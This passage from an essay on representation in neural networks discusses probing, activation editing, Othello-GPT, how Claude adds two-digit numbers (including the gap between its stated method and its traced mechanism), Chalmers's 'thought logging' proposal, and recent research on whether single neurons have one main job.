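and the probe guesses "English". If it keeps guessing correctly for new sentences, the layer carries information about the language.

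Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe might extract information that the rest of the network couldn't. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where you may get stuck on clues that a clever friend can follow, but can probably follow any that a child can. A simple probe's failure is much weaker evidence than its success, because the information may be there in a form that the probe can't read.

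A successful probe may also be detecting something other than what the researchers intended. Yetman describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes did well until the researchers tested them on negated versions of the statements, where some did worse than chance. A probe would fail like this if it had learned to detect whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, since it would then classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

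Even if a probe reads the right information, that doesn't show that the network uses it. The information could be like the sentence stamped on the underside of the wired robot, which a mechanic can read but which never affects the wheels.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes can produce plausible results even for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. This can happen because random weights scramble the input but often don't destroy it, and a probe can learn to unscramble it. The title refers to researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes.

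### Changing the activations

To test whether a network uses the information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to its output. In the example with two units, adding half of each probe weight to the matching activation changes 1 and −3 to 2 and −2.5. The probe's total is now

2 × 2 + 1 × (−2.5) = 1.5,

so it guesses "French". This had to happen, because the edit was designed to raise the total. What matters is whether the network now handles the English sentence as if it were French.

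Replacing one content with another is more informative about what units represent than switching the units off. If the translation gets worse when they are off, the units were doing something, but that isn't good evidence about what they represent. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens when Claude has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude answers "Austin", and the researchers found internal states for Texas, although the question doesn't mention Texas. When they replaced these with internal states for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Damage to some general-purpose part of the network might have produced nonsense, but would be unlikely to produce the capital of California.

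Interventions have their own problems. Removing one state may change nothing if another can produce the same answer, as with removing only one of Inspector Clouseau's two beliefs about the butler. With a network, you can at least run the same input again and remove the other state, or both. An edit may also change two contents at once if one pattern of activations carries both. Yetman recommends a check by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which tests whether probes for the second content still give the same readings after the edit.

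Méloux and colleagues' warning about random networks also applies to causal analyses. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. An edit that produces a specific and unlikely answer, such as "Sacramento", rules out more of these alternatives than an edit that only makes the network perform worse.

### Memorised patterns or representations?

Yetman uses these methods to argue that representations drive some of what language models do. The main rival explanation is that a model is a huge look-up table of inputs and outputs memorised in training. A table of products up to 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. So if a model does well on inputs that are really unlike its training data, it probably isn't just looking up the answer.

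By "look-up table", the non-representational option, Yetman means a table that pairs each input directly with a response. For example, a table for a board game could list a reply to every sequence of moves without containing anything about the position on the board. The name is slightly confusing because the lookup robot's table was the clearest example of explicit representation. A line in that table is about shelter, and a routine uses it to decide where to steer.

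In one experiment that Yetman discusses, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour names with the numbers computers use to specify colours. They then tested it on colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time. They also "rotated" the colours, so that each name had a new number but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model can hardly have memorised these false pairings, but it still scored 36 percent. When they shuffled the pairings at random, it scored 13 percent. The difference suggests that the model was using the relations between colours.

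One objection is that a table can generalise if it matches inputs approximately. Suppose a translation table sorts English words by pairs of neighbouring letters. "Kitty" isn't in the table, but it shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the table returns the French word for "kitten". Yetman replies that the system is then comparing the input to stored representations of letter pairs. That seems fair, although it makes the two explanations less different than they first appeared.

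Yetman doesn't think good performance is enough to prove representation. Suppose Maha has to collect her children from school on a new route home. She might use a map, or she might habitually turn right whenever she is lost and happen to reach the school. In the second case, Yetman says, she conforms to a rule without representing it. Cummins says something similar about CHESS and its queen. A defender of procedural representation would want to know why Maha has the habit, and whether it has worked for her before.

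Unlike the definition used here, Yetman's four conditions don't require that a representation can be wrong. Yetman's reason is that errors don't always cause failure. Someone whose map of Toronto is right only about the highways can still navigate successfully if they stay on the highways. But the map is still wrong about the other streets, so the example doesn't show that something could be a representation without being *able* to be wrong.

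### A network that plays Othello

The best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues (not the sea urchin researchers) trained in 2023. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip over.

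*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network learned from lists of moves such as "A4, E6, B3" and never saw a board or the rules. It still predicted legal moves 99.99 percent of the time. When the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible lines of play, it scored 99.98 percent on a test that included them, so it can't have been repeating games it had seen.

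The team then trained probes to read the position off its activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Simple probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, while more complicated ones had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues instead labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. With these labels, simple probes were right more than 99 percent of the time from the end of the fourth layer onward.

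The choice of labels matters because a disc is black either when it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or when it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is White. A simple probe can't combine these two facts to get the colour, for the same reason that a single neuron couldn't detect whether exactly one of two cells was on. So the activations make explicit to a simple probe whose disc is on a square, but not its colour. Someone who had tried only the colour labels might have concluded that the board was much harder to read than it is.

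Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed to fit the edited board. For example, suppose it is Black's turn, and three neighbouring squares in a line contain nothing, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If you edit the activations to represent the middle disc as Black's, there is nothing left to trap in that line, and the network should stop predicting the move unless another line makes it legal.

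This is good evidence of representation in a fairly demanding sense. After the edit, the network's internal state is wrong about the actual game, and you can predict the network's mistakes from the way the state is wrong, so the edit does more than cause a malfunction. The state also meets Ramsey's requirement, because it works as a stand-in for the board.

### One board, many small rules

Later research suggests that the network works out the Othello board with many small rules, although the experiment could give the impression that it contains a tidy model of the game. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron in an early layer that seems to mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule doesn't cover the other 60 squares or other directions.

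Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from up to four yes-or-no questions about the position and the last move. The trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. The other neurons may follow longer rules or take part in computations spread over many neurons.

The team then switched off the neurons that seemed to detect one particular way of making a move legal, such as a certain diagonal. Excluding squares near the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the positions where that diagonal made it legal, but in only 8 percent of those where a different line did. The neurons therefore matter mainly when the pattern they detect makes the move legal. Even then, the probability usually did not fall that far,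 and Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

Whether the network has a unified model or a set of local rules therefore depends on what is being modelled. The network has a vehicle for the current state of each square, which later layers read. Many separate rules keep these vehicles up to date, but that doesn't stop them from representing the position. If a single structure also embodied a rule of the game, such as "a legal move must trap a line", damaging it should affect legal moves everywhere. The effects of damage here were mostly local, so by Davies's test this network looks more like Copied, with its 676 separate filters, than like Shared.

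The network doesn't always use its representation of the board, either. Yetman reports that late in a game it often computes its next move before it has computed the position. By then, almost every empty square is a legal move, so it can predict well without representing which player's disc is on each square.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the biology of a large language model*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers without writing out any steps. The researchers trained a second model to imitate parts of Claude using units that are easier to interpret, which they call *features*. They traced how these features influence each other, then altered some in Claude to check the results.

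When Claude adds 36 and 59, two main processes run at the same time:

- One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for a sum near 92.
- The other works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates another for a sum that ends in 5.

Together, they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. It is 3 away, while the next nearest, 85, is 7 away. A rough estimate is enough because any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the right answer.

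Claude can't detect a particular sum in a single step. Suppose that one unit receives a separate contribution from each of the two numbers, and that it is on whenever they add up to a positive total. Write *s*(1, 4) for its total when the numbers are 1 and 4. Then

*s*(1, 4) + *s*(2, 3) = *s*(1, 3) + *s*(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the unit is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right must be positive too. The unit would therefore also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. The features for pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, provide the extra step that the network needs.

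In the companion paper, *Circuit tracing*, also in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers suppressed individual features. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last digit but left the estimate mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91. The first answer fits Claude adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but this may be a coincidence, because adding 6 to itself would have given 92 in the second case. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the estimate but not the last digit.

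The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For example, Claude had to complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and correctly predicted the year 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude can also use such features for intermediate results. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 help it reach 27, although by default they make it more likely to answer 9.

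These features are good candidates for explicit representations because they are distinct states that later parts of the network use in several ways, and replacing one with another changes the answer as we would expect from what they are thought to represent.

### "Carried the 1"

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced how Claude had produced the 95 in that conversation, they found the same two processes as before.

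Part of the explanation is roughly right, since Claude does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But the researchers found nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1, and Claude doesn't need to carry it, because the estimate of 92 already allows for it. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights to predict the right numbers.

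The researchers may have missed some carrying, since Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the procedure differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three other language models represent numbers along a kind of spiral, and they think the models add by rotating it, like the hands of a clock. On a clock with ten hours, going 9 hours on from 6 takes you to 5, which is the last digit of the sum. *Circuit tracing* treats the two descriptions as compatible, and neither involves carrying.

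The example separates three things that are easy to run together:

| Where to look | What you find for 36 + 59 | How the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| what Claude says | it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens | they asked |
| what its activations carry | the sum is near 92 and ends in 5 | they traced the features and altered them |
| what its procedure embodies | the last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum | they saw how the features affect each other across many sums |

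Piccinini and Hetherington define an explicit representation as one that the agent can easily put into words. Oddly, by that definition, Claude explicitly represents a method it isn't using but doesn't explicitly represent the sum's rough size, which it is using.

The third row might involve procedural representation. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one feature is active for the pair of digits 6 and 9, and another for the result, but no activation represents the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. That fact is in the connection between the two features. You could change it by changing the connection, whereas the experiment with the journal only changed which pair of digits was active.

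This connection covers more than one memorised sum. Of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 200 add a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, in either order. The same feature can serve all 200, as well as dates and tables of measurements, so by Davies's test they have a common cause. The more general rule in the table is less unified. Claude seems to have a separate feature for each of the 55 pairs of digits, so it may embody something more like 55 small facts than one law of addition.

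### A log of an AI's thoughts

If a model's own account can be this far off, another way to find out what it thinks would be useful. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes building systems that use a model's internal workings to identify its *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the rain to stop. A "thought logging" system would take a description of the model's algorithm, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, and list the model's attitudes over time. Chalmers says we can do this for humans only piecemeal, mostly from their behaviour.

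Such a log might record that Claude takes the sum of 36 and 59 to be near 92 and to end in 5. These may not be beliefs in the ordinary sense, but Chalmers is open to logging other attitudes too. It is less clear whether the log should also include a belief that the last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of their sum.

There is a case for including "it thinks it should get its queen out early" in the log of the chess program in Dennett's story. A log is supposed to help us understand and predict what a system does, and this would be the most useful line for someone about to play against the program. It might even be true, on the view that we can ascribe beliefs because of how a whole agent behaves.

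If a log of beliefs included procedural content, it would be hard to know where to stop. A log for the wired robot could include "shelter is dark", "turning away from light leads to shelter" and "the left wheel is on the left". All of these fit how the robot works, but none corresponds to a separate state. A system also can't reason with procedural content as it can with a belief. If the log lists a rule about last digits as one of Claude's beliefs, a reader might expect Claude to mention the rule when someone asks how it adds, but Claude described carrying instead.

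Chalmers also suggests *mechanism logging*, which would record the mechanisms responsible for each attitude. This seems a better place to record procedural content. Next to "the sum ends in 5", the log could include the fact that a feature for 6 and 9 produced this state, and that the same feature is used in 200 two-digit sums. A reader would then know which generalisation the mechanism embodies, and the generalisation wouldn't have to be listed as a thought. Ramsey could accept such a log too, since its entries don't imply that the mechanism has content.

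### Neurons with one main job

Anthropic's researchers traced features instead of neurons because single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. Several studies in late 2026 challenged this account.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how you treat weak activations and what you count as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do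 it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These might look like unrelated jobs if you only saw the finished neuron.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, tests a related model. The researchers wrote a short description of each neuron they examined. Given this description, another AI model could distinguish passages that the neuron responds to from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92 percent of activations in the parts of the network they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They still say that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

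Models still need many neurons for each piece of text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 percent to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but more neurons in total. In one family of models, the smallest needed 38 percent of its neurons and the largest needed 22 percent, which was about twenty times as many neurons.

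Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron adds "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts if judged only by what activates it, but its output is the same in both cases.

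If these findings hold up, single neurons are often reasonable vehicles for temporary contents, which makes explicit representations easier to find in activations. But explicit representation doesn't require single-neuron vehicles, because on Steiner's definition a vehicle can be spread over many neurons, like a digit on a calculator's display. A neat description of what a neuron does also doesn't prove that it represents anything, since a gun's firing pin has one main job without representing anything.

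The findings also don't show that each fact has its own neuron. The "John" neuron helps with at least two facts, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In this respect, these models are like the small network that learned about dogs and fish. But in the language models, the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so you can often see how the model puts its answer together. That weakens the 1990 argument against beliefs, which assumed that nobody could pick out the parts of a network that matter for one fact.

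These experiments provide even less evidence about general rules. Many neurons in Othello-GPT have clear descriptions, but each description is about particular squares. To find out whether anything in the network embodies the rule that a move must trap a line, you would have to change one structure and see whether that affects moves all over the board.
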